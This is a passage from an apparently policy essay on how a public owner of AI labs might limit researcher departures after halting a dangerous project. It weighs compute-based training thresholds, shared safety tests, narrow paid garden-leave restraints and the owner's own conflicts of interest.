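Planned training is harder to hide, since a large run needs thousands of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher helped to write, uses planned training as a trigger. It would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² computing operations and ban those above 10²⁴. It would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Training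 Thinking Machines' first model took about 11 times the 10²⁴ limit, so the treaty would have banned it, although the company had hardly any customers at the time.

These limits are far too strict for a rule meant only to treat spinouts like large labs. A threshold of 10²⁵, as in the Sanders bill, would be enough if it applied to planned training, whether or not the company had any sales.

The weakness of this approach is that many ideas need little computing power. Scher cites an analysis that found that about half of the innovations behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A small spinout could do such work without reaching the threshold. But ideas that look good in small experiments often fail in large ones, so the spinout would eventually have to plan a big run or sell the idea to someone who could.

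### Giving safety methods away

A public owner could also order its labs to publish their safety tests and tools and let anyone use them for free. Researchers could still leave, but the places they went would be somewhat safer. A spinout with 50 employees, for example, could use tests it could never afford to develop. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies partly on the same idea, and written safety policies have already spread through publication.

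A lab that published its safety methods would lose whatever commercial advantage they gave it, which a public owner should mind less than a private one. Some methods would have to stay secret, because a detailed description of how a filter catches questions about biological weapons also helps people get around it. A careless lab could ignore what others publish, unless the government made the published tests a condition of selling models.

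| Measure | Move to a rival | Spinout | Move abroad | Harm to staff | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary paid leave | Delayed for those who accept | Delayed for those who accept | Delayed for those who accept | Very low | No |
| Better terms for staying | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely | None | No |
| Secrecy duty on named methods | Person can move, method can't | Person can move, method can't | Person can move, method can't | Moderate, with a risk of prosecution | Yes |
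| Personal license | Halted work barred | Halted work barred | Little effect | High | Yes |
| Coverage by planned training | No effect | New lab comes under the rule | No effect | Low | Yes |
| Free safety methods | Less harmful | Less harmful | Less harmful | None | No |

Coverage by planned training looks like the best measure that needs a law, because it closes the largest gap in the Sanders bill and barely restricts researchers. But it does nothing about moves to an existing rival, where a researcher can probably do the most with what she knows. Only a rule that also binds the rival would solve that problem.

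### The case for letting researchers leave

Restricting where people can work tends to hold down their pay, because an employer doesn't have to match offers that its staff can't accept. Stephan (2026), in *A Competition Law Perspective*, argues that non-compete clauses resemble illegal agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff. He thinks they do the most harm to people on middle and low incomes, who can't afford months without work. Frontier researchers are not in that position, but a lab might put the same clause in the contracts of its junior engineers and office staff.

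Restrictions also protect established companies. A newcomer needs experienced people, and nearly all of them already work for someone else. If Anthropic's founders had been unable to leave OpenAI in 2020, OpenAI would have had one less competitor, and researchers who distrusted it would have had fewer places to go. Slowing moves can also slow useful research, since people who change employers take good ideas with them as well as dangerous ones.

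The ability to leave also gives staff some power over a careless lab. Jan Leike criticized OpenAI's safety culture and was working at Anthropic within weeks. Managers who know their staff can do the same have a reason to listen before people resign. If Leike had faced a year without work in his field, he might have kept quiet, and so might others who shared his concerns.

But a departure can also speed up the commercial race, as Anthropic's founding did according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026).

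Staff can use the same power to oppose caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had not accused him of breaking a safety rule, so the episode did not test whether such a rule could be enforced. But the board had the legal power to choose the chief executive and still could not keep him out. A public owner with half of a lab's shares could face the same threat the first time it halted a popular project.

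A compulsory six-month wait would have weakened that threat, because anyone Microsoft hired couldn't have started until May. It would have weakened a threat to leave over poor safety just as much.

Many researchers would prefer rules that apply to every lab. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from lab employees, asks the US government to support an international effort, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines signed it. If every lab had to follow the same rules, a public owner would have much less reason to restrict where its researchers work.

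### A narrow restraint

Most of these objections apply to broad, unpaid restrictions. Suppose a lab has 3,000 technical employees, and 30 of them worked on a halted project. A rule could bar only those 30 from that line of work for a year, while the fund made up any pay they lost. New companies could still hire the other 99% of the staff at any time, and wages would hardly change.

English courts already prefer restraints of this kind. CMS's *Guide to restrictive covenants and garden leave* advises employers to limit a non-compete to the competing activities the employee carries out, and notes that a shorter period is more likely to be reasonable in a fast-moving industry. Stephan, who wants Britain to ban non-compete clauses completely, accepts garden leave as a less restrictive way to protect an employer.

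A narrow rule would still restrict the people who know most about the halted project, including whether the lab has actually stopped it. They should be free to move immediately to a regulator, a non-profit such as LawZero, or any lab that has accepted the same halt. The restriction should also end early if someone else publishes the method, because it would no longer be secret.

The rule would still be hard to enforce, like any ban on a single project. A broader ban would be easier to enforce, but it would have the drawbacks that the narrow one avoids.

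### When the owner profits from the restraint

A public owner would have a financial reason to restrict its researchers' moves even when their work wasn't dangerous. Suppose a fund owns half of a lab worth $1 trillion. If one team left and the lab's value fell by 2% as a result, the fund would lose $10 billion. Its managers might be tempted to call the team's work dangerous, and outsiders who couldn't see the work would have trouble proving them wrong.

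Public owners don't always act in the public interest. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) warn that owning shares would also give the government a reason to suppress competition. They point to Norway, whose wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them greener. They would rather tax AI companies and have public institutions build their own models.

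A fund that owned half of every large lab would have another conflict of interest, because it would gain if the labs stopped outbidding each other for researchers. It could get much of the effect of an illegal no-poach pact by approving long waiting periods at all of the labs and describing each period as a safety measure.

Some of this is fairly easy to prevent. A restraint could apply only to work that the lab has stopped, and lapse on the day the lab resumes it or sells the results. The fund could pay for the leave out of its own dividends, so that restricting people always costs it money. A separate agency that owns no shares could decide which projects are dangerous enough to justify a restraint. But that agency would need technical experts, and it would have to hire them from the same small group that the labs are competing to hire.
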